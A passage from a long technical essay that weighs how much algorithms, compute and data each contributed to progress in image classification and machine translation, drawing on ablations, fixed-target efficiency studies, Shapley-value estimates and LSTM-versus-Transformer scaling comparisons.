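Some of the evidence suggests that these techniques help less in small networks. Shortcuts gave no gain at 18 layers, and neither did dropout at 5 million weights. On Penn Treebank, removing the forget gate raised perplexity by 9 percent in the small networks and by 23 percent in the large ones. Batch normalisation made Baidu's speech recogniser worse when it had a single recurrent layer, and ReLU alone did little for the 1989 digit network.

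For recurrent networks, though, the reply mostly fails. Gradients vanish because sequences are long, and ten steps are enough even in a network with one unit. Hochreiter identified the problem in 1991, when networks were tiny. Jozefowicz and colleagues tested whether networks could read five symbols and repeat them, and an LSTM with 25,000 weights solved the task in under four minutes. Greff and colleagues found the forget gate essential in networks that took about a day to train on one ordinary processor.

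Some of the ideas also helped small feed-forward networks. Ioffe and Szegedy found that batch normalisation made a digit network with three hidden layers of 100 units learn faster and reach higher accuracy. Depth also causes trouble in networks with few weights. On CIFAR-10, a plain 56-layer network with 0.85 million weights had a higher training error than a plain 20-layer one. Adding up the 56-layer network's layers gives about 0.13 billion multiply-adds per image, and it trained for 64,000 steps of 128 images, so training took about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. That is a little over 1 percent of AlexNet's compute and about as much as Cireşan and colleagues used in 2010 to train their best perceptron on one graphics card.

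The same run would have taken about 800 years on the workstation that trained the 1989 digit network, so nobody in the 1990s could have discovered that 56 layers do worse than 20. For residual connections, then, the objection is right about the timing, because compute had to grow before anyone could run into the problem. But compute alone doesn't deserve the credit, since the plain 34-layer network used twice the compute of the 18-layer one and did worse.

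## Statistical estimates from published image classifiers

An ablation measures the effect of one idea in one network. Some researchers have tried to estimate the combined effect of a decade of ideas by comparing the accuracy of many published image classifiers with the compute and data used to train each one. The claim that algorithms and compute contributed about equally to progress in vision comes from such comparisons.

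### The falling cost of matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. Their copy of AlexNet had a top-5 accuracy of 79.1 percent after 90 epochs. They compared it with 15 later networks, mostly public copies that they trained with standard settings, and counted the epochs each needed to reach that accuracy. The table lists the networks that held the record for least compute at some point.

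| Network | Epochs to match AlexNet | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving from cheaper epochs | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The savings from less compute per epoch and from fewer epochs multiply. An epoch of GoogLeNet took 2.6 times as much compute as an epoch of AlexNet, but GoogLeNet needed so few epochs that it used less compute in total. The ShuffleNets, designed for phones, saved more by reducing compute per epoch than by needing fewer epochs.

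The compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, gives a factor of 11 over the same period. For this one target, the gain from new ideas was about four times the gain from Moore's law.

The 44-fold figure is based only on the network that needed the least compute at each date, and many good networks needed more. The 11-layer VGG network ended up more accurate than AlexNet but took 38 percent more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50 reached that accuracy with a little less than half of AlexNet's compute.

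Hernandez and Brown attribute the savings to five causes: batch normalisation, residual connections, sparsity, architecture search and choosing the right network size. They credit sparsity, meaning layers in which each output connects to only some of the inputs, with GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold saving. That leaves a factor of 5.8 in ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold saving for batch normalisation and residual connections. They credit architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs, with the 1.8-fold step from ShuffleNet to EfficientNet. When they shrank ResNet-50 to suit the low accuracy target, with no other changes, it needed 2.1 times less compute.

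They ran few ablations and based this list mostly on indirect evidence, including what the inventors themselves had credited. They also warn that the gains may combine in unpredictable ways. Indeed, multiplying batch normalisation's reported 14-fold saving by GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold saving gives about 60-fold, which is more than ShuffleNet v2's total saving.

### How firm is the 44?

AlexNet reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 epochs, and its last 28 epochs added almost nothing. If training had stopped then, the estimated saving in compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The estimate therefore depends on how long AlexNet was trained in 2012.

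Other choices probably make the figure too low. The copy of AlexNet probably started from better weights than the original, which made the baseline seem to need less compute than it did, and nobody had tuned the later networks to reach a low target quickly. But the count covers only the final training run. It leaves out the compute used to search for EfficientNet's design, and that search was one of the five causes.

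The choice of accuracy target seems to make little difference, at least between two fairly close ones. The compute needed to match ResNet-50's accuracy, 92.9 percent top-5, fell tenfold in four years, a halving every 17 months. The price of training fell much faster. In DAWNBench, a contest for fast and cheap training, entrants cut the cost of reaching that accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 within a year of the contest's announcement. This 184-fold drop reflects new algorithms as well as faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and better use of each chip.

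People still set training-speed records on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training photographs. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, also reached 95 percent accuracy in 10.4 seconds and 96 percent in 46.3 seconds on the same Nvidia A100 chip. Part of the speed came from a less random way of mirroring the training images, which beat the usual way wherever mirroring helped at all. Jordan's code collection, *CIFAR-10 Airbench*, has since lowered the times to 2.59 seconds for 94 percent and 27.3 seconds for 96 percent. A 2026 LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, gives the record for 94 percent as 1.98 seconds, by a group called Hiverge, and uses it as the starting point for a test of whether AI models can speed up training further.

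The 96 percent record takes 3.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about a tenth of what an 18-layer ResNet needs to reach the same accuracy with standard training. The 94 percent record in Jordan's collection takes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The 110-layer ResNet of 2015 took about 40 times as much, roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by the standard formula, to reach 93.6 percent. This comparison favors the newer work, because the designers of the 2015 network were not trying to reduce training compute. Still, it suggests that the savings on ImageNet were not specific to that dataset.

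A deeper limit, which Hernandez and Brown acknowledge, is that a fixed target can only measure abilities that somebody has already reached. The 44-fold saving starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out any saving AlexNet made over the methods of 2011. Nobody knows how much compute Fisher vectors would have needed to match AlexNet, or whether any amount would have been enough, and this is the most important missing number for explaining why CNNs rose.

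### The growth of the largest training runs

Compute grew far more than 44-fold. OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law accounts for a factor of 8 over six years, so the remaining factor of nearly 40,000 must have come mostly from using more chips for longer.

Hernandez and Brown multiplied this increase in compute by the 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute". This is how much more compute a 2012 network would have needed to match the largest systems of 2018 if it had been scaled up without better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 80 percent of the increase and algorithms for 20 percent. They thought the 25-fold estimate was too low, because it might leave out another factor of 100 or more from new abilities. Including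 a factor of 100 raises the share of algorithms to 38 percent.

The multiplication is also shaky because the factor of 25 describes image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy, while the largest runs of 2018 trained systems for games such as Go. The compute used to train image classifiers grew more slowly. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) report in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that AlexNet used two GPUs for five to six days in 2012, a ResNeXt used eight GPUs for more than ten days in 2017, and an image classifier named NoisyStudent used about a thousand of Google's TPU chips for six days in 2019. The 300,000-fold growth is therefore weak evidence of how much of the progress on ImageNet came from compute. Estimating that share requires a way to divide credit within one task.

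### Shapley values by hand

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could have joined. For the 1989 digit network that Karpathy retrained, it gave modern methods about 70 percent of the improvement and extra data about 30 percent. The counts of misread digits show where those shares come from. The count fell from 82 to 32 with modern methods alone, to 54 with more data alone and to 24 with both, and the two changes can come in either order:

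- Methods first: the methods remove 82 − 32 = 50 errors, then the data removes 32 − 24 = 8.
- Data first: the data removes 82 − 54 = 28 errors, then the methods remove 54 − 24 = 30.

On average, the methods remove (50 + 30) / 2 = 40 of the 58 errors, or 69 percent, and the data removes (8 + 28) / 2 = 18, or 31 percent.

Another way to read the same numbers is that removing 30 of the errors required better methods, removing 8 required more data, and either change alone would have removed the remaining 20. The Shapley value divides those 20 equally between the two changes. The equal split is fair because it favours neither side, but it isn't a fact about the network.

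Compute gets no share here, although the runs with better methods or more data also trained for longer. Estimating its share would take eight runs, one for every combination of old or new methods, data and compute, and then an average over the six orders in which the three could be changed from old to new. Researchers have run such combinations in some older fields. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a comparison in which researchers ran new linear optimisation programs on old machines and old programs on new ones. Between 2001 and 2020, machines became about 20 times faster, while the algorithms improved about 9-fold for ordinary linear problems and about 50-fold for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers.

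Nobody has done the same for ImageNet, which would mean, for example, training AlexNet with the images and compute of a network from 2020. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted a formula to published results and used it to predict the results of combinations that nobody had run.

### A formula fitted to 124 image classifiers

Their sample has 124 networks tested on ImageNet and extends the one that Thompson and colleagues had collected. The formula, without its term for random noise, is:

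accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)
D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Accuracy means top-1 accuracy, and σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function. The formula measures compute and images in multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. Because it multiplies two numbers that cannot exceed 1, plenty of compute can't make up for too few images, or the reverse.

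Algorithms have no variable of their own in this formula. The year stands in for them, so whatever improved with time, after allowing for compute and images, counts as algorithmic progress. Working the formula through for a few cases shows how much weight each part carries:

| Case | Predicted top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| AlexNet's year, compute and images | 60.7% |
| 100 times the images | 63.0% |
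| 100 times the compute | 71.2% |
| AlexNet's compute and images, but in 2018 | 75.1% |
| All three changes | 83.4% |

AlexNet's actual accuracy was about 63 percent. In this table, six years of ideas raise accuracy more than a hundredfold increase in compute does, and a hundredfold increase in images has little effect by itself.

Erdil and Besiroglu used the formula to calculate Shapley shares for pairs of well-known networks. The networks included BiT-L, a very large ResNet, and ViT-H/14, a vision Transformer, both pretrained on hundreds of millions of Google's images.

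| From | To | Points of error removed | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 13.8 | 65% | 35% | Same images |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 17.6 | 71% | 29% | Same images |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 24.2 | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 24.8 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 10.4 | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 6.6 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

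(The paper prints 23.7 and 24.0 points for the first two rows, but its other rows imply the values given here.)

Algorithms account for between a quarter and 71 percent of the gain in accuracy, depending on which pair of classifiers is compared. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and compute were roughly equally important, with algorithms contributing more in the early years and compute more later. The shares barely change if the calculation uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer instead of accuracy.

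They also expressed the value of ideas as a halving time. One year has the same effect on C as multiplying the compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. The compute needed for a given C therefore halves every ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 = 0.67 years, or eight months. Refitting the formula to many random resamples of the networks gave a mean halving time of nine months.

The 95 percent interval around that mean runs from about 4 to 25 months. Because halvings compound, the saving over the seven years from 2012 to 2019 would be tenfold at the slow end of the interval, about 670-fold with a halving every nine months, and more than ten-million-fold at the fast end. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving and the 11-fold gain from Moore's law both fall within this range. The sample shows that algorithms improved, but it doesn't establish that they improved faster than hardware.

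### What the year stands in for

The 65 percent share of algorithms for ResNet-50 depends on the publication date used. ResNet-50 came out three years after AlexNet and took about 5.7 times its compute. In C, the three years add 0.48 and the compute adds 0.27, so the years account for 64 percent. The small time term in D explains most of the remaining difference. ResNet appeared online at the end of 2015 and in a conference volume in 2016. Dating it to 2016 would raise the share of algorithms to about 70 percent, though the network is the same.

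The formula also assumes that ideas arrive at a steady rate. If compute grew little per year between two networks, the formula will attribute a large share to algorithms, regardless of what researchers invented in those years. Erdil and Besiroglu say their data are too limited to tell whether the rate was constant. So the falling share of algorithms in the later pairs reflects faster growth in compute and images, and is not evidence that researchers ran out of ideas.

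Many things besides ideas also changed over time. Later teams ran more trials to tune their settings, and the sample omits the compute those trials used. A better learning rate found this way therefore counts as algorithmic progress, even though the team found it by using compute. If compute also makes ideas more valuable, as it did for residual connections, part of the effect attributed to the year comes from compute and ideas together.

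For language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) turns this last point into an alternative explanation by treating the saving from a new method as dependent on the scale at which people use it. Since compute budgets have grown steadily, a few ideas whose value rises with scale would look like a steady stream of new ones. The paper concludes that growth in compute, rather than the passing of time, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. Nobody has repeated the analysis for the 124 image classifiers, but the formula used for them is open to the same objection, because it makes the value of a year's progress depend only on the year, not on scale.

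### Why the halving time moves with the target

The harder the target, the more the later ideas seem to be worth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the halving time for several targets:

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time of the compute needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The last row follows from the formula. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images and the methods of 2012, σ(D) is 0.856, and σ(C) can't exceed 1, so no amount of compute could have taken a 2012 network above 85.6 percent on those images. As the target approaches that ceiling, the compute that old methods need approaches infinity and the halving time approaches zero.

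The estimates are hard to believe even at 80 percent. The formula implies that methods from 2012 would have needed nearly 100,000 times AlexNet's compute, and methods from 2018 about 50 times. The first figure is an extrapolation far beyond any network in the early part of the sample, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the formula outside its range.

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two reasons why their nine months is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, but their own table gives 7.7 months at 60 percent, so this explains hardly any of the gap. The second is that published results benefit from faster software libraries, while the copies in the earlier study would all have shared the same ones. This also seems unlikely to explain much, because they estimated compute mainly by counting operations, and a faster library carries out the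 same operations in less time. The two samples also differ, because Erdil and Besiroglu left out copies of earlier networks and every network that came from architecture search. The second rule excludes EfficientNet, the endpoint of the 44-fold saving.

### The small share of data

A comparison of AlexNet and ResNet-50 attributes none of the improvement to data, because both networks trained on the same images. ImageNet's 1.28 million images may have been essential to both, but this comparison cannot measure their contribution.

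The estimate of the effect of extra images rests on thin evidence, because most of the networks trained on ImageNet alone. In about 5 percent of the random resamples, the terms for data took unrealistic values, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to add a mild prior, which pulls each coefficient towards zero. The extra images also mostly showed different things from those in ImageNet and had noisy labels. Training on one such set, Google's photographs, removed only 8 percent of a ResNet's errors. The estimate therefore reflects the value of that kind of data.

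The same weakness affects their finding that ideas mainly saved compute, and that this effect explains 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as ideas that saved data. This is surprising because, in studies of single networks, dropout, label smoothing and distorted images all worked by limiting overfitting, as more images would have done. Their interval for the yearly change in how efficiently networks used data runs from a loss of 47 percent to a gain of 134 percent, so the sample can't rule out that ideas saved a good deal of data. Methods against overfitting may also appear in the formula as savings of compute, since they make long training worthwhile.

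### How well compute predicts accuracy

Thompson and colleagues took a simpler approach and made a stronger claim for compute. They searched more than a thousand papers for networks whose compute they could work out, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of error and compute. The main estimate in a revised version from 2022 uses 80 networks tested on ImageNet, and finds that ten times the compute goes with a top-1 error about 17 percent lower. At that rate, halving the error takes more than 5,000 times the compute, with an interval from 1,500 to 17,500.

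Compute alone explains 71 percent of the variance in the logarithm of error, so the amount of compute each network used predicts most of the differences in error. This does not mean that compute produced 71 percent of the progress. Later networks had better methods as well as more compute, so compute also tracks improvements in methods.

Adding the year to the fitted line raises the explained variance by 11 points, to 82 percent. Three years of progress are then worth the same as ten times the compute, which implies a halving time of about 11 months. That is close to the nine months from the other formula, though the two estimates share much of their data. The split between 71 points for compute and 11 for the year depends on the order in which the variables are added, as Karpathy's errors do. Compute was added first, so its 71 points include all the variance that the two variables explain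 in common. None of the main regressions adds the year first, so they don't show how many of the 71 points could be attributed to the year instead.

The estimates also changed a lot between versions. In the 2020 version, compute explained only 43 percent of the variance, and halving the error took about 500 (2⁹) times as much compute. The version two years later included more networks, and its estimate of that factor was ten times larger.

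Thompson and colleagues also worked out a theoretical estimate. Suppose a network needs at least as many weights as it has training examples. Compute grows with the number of weights times the number of examples, so it grows at least with the square of the number of examples. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the examples and 4² = 16 times the compute. The observed 5,000-fold increase is far larger than both this bound and the 34-fold increase implied by the Baidu experiments with ResNets.

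The last comparison is puzzling, because a figure for the whole field includes the effect of new ideas and should look better than one for a single design. Thompson and colleagues think experiments on one design mislead because researchers start with a good network and shrink it, and the small versions do badly for their size. Their example is NASNet, a design found by automated search. If the slope measured on small NASNets had continued, a NASNet with the compute of one of the largest vision networks would have had an error of 6.85 percent, more than two points lower than that of the best network anyone had built.

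Training on a fixed set of images probably explains part of the difference too. The Baidu group added images along with compute, while many of the ImageNet classifiers got more compute on the same 1.28 million images. Extra compute alone did little for the Facebook networks and made one of Google's worse. On this reading, the 5,000 reflects how little extra compute helps when the number of images stays fixed. Some of the remaining errors are also mistakes in the labels, which more compute can't remove.

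### Newer estimates

Research since 2022 has mostly shifted to language models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still takes its rate of algorithmic progress in vision from Erdil and Besiroglu, but omits the wide interval around their estimate. It gives the rate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.5, which halves the compute required every nine months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the fixed-target method to recent AI models, looking for later models that match an earlier one's ability with less compute. It finds savings between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median rate of about 10-fold a year, but calls the method quite unreliable because there are so few cases. The yearly rate can become enormous when two models are released close together. A fivefold saving within a month would be 5¹²-fold, or 244 million-fold, a year. Hernandez and Brown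 avoided this problem by following one target for seven years.

### A series that starts in 2012

These samples cannot explain AlexNet's victory because each uses AlexNet as its baseline and includes neither Fisher vectors nor the CNNs of the 1990s. They are relevant to the scale claim, that most of the improvement since 2012 came from compute and data. They suggest that compute and algorithms each contributed a large part of that improvement, with wide error bars on both. They provide no direct evidence on the waiting claim.

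For the earlier period, Thompson and colleagues place the turning point at the move to GPUs, which sped up neural networks 5 to 15 times at first and more than 35 times by 2012. They argue this from the historical record, not from their regressions.

The other formula gives only a doubtful estimate for 1998, when LeCun's seven-layer CNN came out. With that year and AlexNet's compute and images, it predicts a top-1 accuracy of 17 percent, which would mean that the ideas of 1998 were far from ready and that better hardware and ImageNet could not have made them work. But the prediction assumes that ideas improved as steadily between 1998 and 2012 as they did afterwards, when far more people were working on them. If CNN methods hardly changed until the last two or three of those years, a 1998 network would have been about as good as a 2009 one, given the same compute and images. The formula has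 no data from either year to test this.

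## Recurrent networks against Transformers as scale grew

Most of the networks in those statistical samples are CNNs, so the samples provide little evidence about what happens when a new design replaces an old one. Machine translation can test the no-new-ideas claim because LSTMs took over there between 2014 and 2016, and Transformers overtook them in 2017.

### LSTMs learn to translate

Before 2014, the best translation programs were phrase-based. They stored short phrases with their translations and pieced new sentences together from them. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) instead used two LSTMs of four layers each. One encoded the English sentence in its final state, a list of 8,000 numbers, and the other generated the French from that state. Together they had 384 million weights and trained on 12 million sentence pairs for about ten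 days on eight GPUs.

Researchers score translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On a standard English–French test, a phrase-based baseline scored 33.3, one pair of LSTMs scored 30.6, and five pairs combined scored 34.8. The combined system was the first purely neural one to clearly beat a phrase-based baseline on a large translation task, although the best system at the time scored 37.0.

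Feeding the English words in reverse order raised a single pair's score from 25.9 to 30.6, because it put the first English words close to the first French words and gave the gradient a short path between them. This 4.7-point gain required no extra compute and was larger than the 4.2 points gained by training five pairs instead of one.

Squeezing a whole sentence into one list of numbers still seemed wasteful. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept the state that the reading network produced at every word. Before writing each French word, their network scores how relevant each English position is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the states:

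context = weight₁ × state₁ + weight₂ × state₂ + … + weightₙ × stateₙ

This is attention. A recurrent network without it scored 17.8 after about five days of training, and one with it scored 26.8 after the same time on the same text. Training the second network much longer raised its score only to 28.5. Equal days don't mean equal compute, since the attention network read each sentence in both directions. The baseline was also weak. The larger LSTM pair with reversed sentences had reached 30.6 without attention, so on this test a bigger network and a free trick could make up for the missing idea. (The two groups used different vocabularies, which also affects BLEU.)

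Google then built a production system for neural translation. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that neural translation had in practice been less accurate than phrase-based translation, especially with very large training sets. More data alone had therefore not put neural networks ahead. Wu and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy to slow training, rare words and a tendency to leave parts of a sentence untranslated.

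Google's 2016 neural translation system had eight LSTM layers to read the source sentence and eight to write the translation, with attention between them. Plain stacks of LSTMs worked well up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight, so Google added residual connections, which image researchers had published the year before. Splitting rare words into pieces raised the BLEU score from 37.9 to 39.0 for French and from 23.1 to 24.6 for German. Training on 36 million English–French sentence pairs took about six days on 96 GPUs. Eight networks combined scored 41.2 on French, and in human comparisons on simple sentences the system made 60 percent fewer errors than Google's phrase-based one.

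The rise of translation with recurrent networks thus came from more data, more compute and at least four ideas from after 1997: attention, residual connections, word pieces and reversed input. Google's system no longer needed reversed input.

### Why recurrence leaves processors idle

A recurrent network has to compute its states one by one, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that backpropagation is also sequential. Training time therefore grows in proportion to sentence length, no matter how many operations the processor can do in parallel.

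Engineers found two ways to partly work around recurrent networks' need to process words in order. They processed many sentences at once, typically 128, though GPU memory limited how many long sentences fit. They also put each layer on its own GPU, so that the second layer could start on word 1 while the first processed word 2. Sutskever and colleagues processed 1,700 words a second on one GPU and 6,300 on eight, a 3.7-fold speed-up.

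The workaround also restricted the design. A layer that reads in both directions has to finish both passes before the next layer can start, so Wu and colleagues let only the lowest reading layer read both ways. If every reading layer had done so, the system could have kept only two GPUs busy at a time. They also took the attention signal from the lowest writing layer, because using the top layer would have removed all parallelism from the writing network.

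### What the Transformer changed

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In a Transformer, every word in a sentence attends to every other word. Each word gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a word's query with all the keys and uses the resulting weights to average the values. Stacking the lists into the matrices Q, K and V handles all the words in a single calculation:

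Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that the gradient of the softmax nearly vanishes. Eight such calculations run side by side in each layer. Attention ignores word order, so the network marks each word's position by adding a pattern of sine waves. During training, the network masks out later words so that it can predict every word of a sentence at once. When it translates a new sentence, it still produces one word at a time.

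For a sentence of n words and a network that represents each word by d numbers, the two kinds of layer compare as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| | Recurrent layer | Self-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | n × d² | n² × d |
| Steps that have to wait for one another | n | 1 |
| Steps a signal takes between the first and last word | n | 1 |

With 50 words and d = 512, a recurrent layer does about 13 million operations and an attention layer about 1.3 million. The counts are equal at 512 words, and at 5,000 words the attention layer does about ten times as many. The Transformer therefore needs less arithmetic than a recurrent network for sentences but more for long documents, though it keeps its advantage of processing words in parallel.

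The last row of the table concerns learning. Gradients in a recurrent network can shrink at every step between two words, and the LSTM's gates only slow this shrinking. Attention connects any two words directly, a property that a faster processor would not have given the LSTM.

Much of the rest of the Transformer was older, including the residual connections around every sub-layer, the ReLU units, and dropout. Removing dropout lowered its BLEU score on English-to-German development data from 25.8 to 24.6, and cutting the eight parallel attention calculations to one lowered it to 24.9. Like AlexNet, the Transformer depended on its supporting techniques about as much as on some of its new parts.

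### The cost of matching a score

Vaswani and colleagues trained a small Transformer for 12 hours and a large one for three and a half days, both on eight GPUs. They compared the results with earlier systems, including ConvS2S, a 2017 translation network built from convolutions:

| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Compute, German (FLOP) | Compute, French (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM, one network | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
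| Google's LSTM, eight networks | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S, one network | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Small Transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large Transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the large Transformer's French score is 41.0.)

The large Transformer scored 3.8 points higher than Google's single LSTM network on German with the same compute, and about two points higher on French with a sixth of the compute. The small Transformer scored below Google's LSTM on French, so the new design still needed some scale when there was more text to learn from.

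Parallel training alone doesn't seem to explain the Transformer's saving in compute. ConvS2S, a convolutional model, also processes all the words in parallel, yet on English-to-French translation it used about as much compute as Google's LSTM and scored only slightly higher.

Hernandez and Brown, who found the 44-fold saving on images, made the same kind of estimate for translation. The small Transformer matched the 2014 LSTM system about 20 percent of the way through its training, and the large one matched Google's system after 68 percent:

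- 2014 system: 4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61 times less compute
- Google's system: 1.4 × 10²⁰ / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 9 times less compute

These savings took three years and one year respectively, and came far faster than on images. The 61-fold saving is the less reliable figure. OpenAI's published count for one network of the 2014 system is 7.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a fifth of the 4.0 × 10¹⁹ used here, so the larger number probably covers all five networks of the ensemble. By the smaller count, a single Transformer would need about 11 times less compute than a single pair of LSTMs, though one pair also scored lower than the ensemble. The Transformer also trained on 36 million sentence pairs, three times as many as the 2014 system, and extra data can reduce the compute needed to reach a target score.

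The unit is a problem for both figures because Vaswani and colleagues estimated operations instead of counting them. They multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of each GPU's sustained speed. If an LSTM leaves part of a GPU idle, the total includes operations that the idle part never performed. The 9-fold reduction therefore reflects both more learning per operation and fuller use of the hardware. Separating these effects requires counting the operations.

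### An advantage that grows with compute

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT compared LSTMs and Transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025 and since revised. They trained both designs at increasing sizes on the same web text, measured the operations with a profiler, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million weights and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The researchers searched for good learning rates at 11 sizes of each design. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

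They fitted the same kind of curve that Hestness and colleagues had used for data, with compute in place of the number of examples:

loss = 1.9 + A × compute^(−a)

They assumed a loss floor of 1.9 for this text. The exponent a is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute removes 19 percent of the Transformer's reducible loss and 14 percent of the LSTM's. Halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM.

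The Transformer's advantage grows with compute because the exponents differ. An LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute (10 raised to the power 0.093/0.067) to match what a Transformer gains from 10 times as much, so the compute an LSTM needs relative to a Transformer grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

| Comparison | Compute the LSTM needs, relative to the Transformer |
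|---|---|
| Easy target, loss of 5.3 | 7.9 times |
| Harder target, loss of 4.4 | 29 times |
| Extrapolated to 2017 compute budgets | about 77 times |
| Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets | about 352 times |

Even the harder target is modest, since a loss of 4.4 is a perplexity of about 80.

The last row compares the LSTM with an early Transformer that follows an older rule for dividing compute between network size and training text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a better rule, which cuts the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

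The MIT group undid four changes that researchers had made to the Transformer since 2017, such as newer activation functions and ways of marking position. Measured one at a time, the changes seemed to multiply to a 3.55-fold gain in efficiency, but undoing all four together reduced efficiency only 1.33-fold and barely moved the scaling exponent. The group compares undoing a single change to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T. Ablations that remove one part at a time, including those of CNNs and LSTMs, may similarly overstate the value of single ideas.

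### How far the extrapolation holds

The 7.9 and the 29 come from curves fitted to actual runs, but the 352 is an extrapolation far beyond them. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per training token (a word or word piece), the group's largest Transformer took at most about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The 2023 budget the group assumes is 1.3 × 10²², about 65,000 times more, so small errors in the curves' exponents can change the result greatly. The group estimates total algorithmic progress up to 2023 at 3,360-fold. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25 percent either way, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, moves that estimate anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold.

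The LSTM may also have been a poor representative of its kind. It had only one layer, a reasonable choice for small runs because one layer beat two at the sizes tested and had the steeper curve. But Wu and colleagues had found that large-scale translation needed deep LSTMs with residual connections, and Sutskever and colleagues had found that each extra layer cut perplexity by nearly 10 percent. The success of one layer at 20 million weights is therefore weak evidence about which LSTM would be best at 20 billion. The gradient in these LSTMs also passed back through only 32 words or word pieces at a time, while the Transformers learned from stretches of 128.

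The MIT group matched its LSTM settings to a strong 2017 recipe and switched off dropout because that lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in a test. They admit that exhaustive tuning at every scale might narrow the gap or change the curve, and that researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers. Hardly anyone has put comparable effort into LSTMs.

Evidence from other groups is mixed. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Droppo and Elibol reported in 2021 that Transformers also have a steeper curve than LSTMs in modelling speech sounds, which makes it less likely that the difference is a fluke of one text collection. Other studies found that changing the architecture barely changed the exponent. One was the Baidu study of LSTMs and highway networks, but it compared only recurrent designs.

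I trust the direction of the result more than its size. The Transformer's lead grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range of the fitted runs, and only a large change in the LSTM's curve would reverse that trend.

### Progress depends on the yardstick

A growing lead complicates the best-known estimate of progress in language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected more than 200 published results on standard text collections from 2012 to 2023 and used a method like the one for image classifiers. Their formula starts from a scaling law with two terms:

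loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

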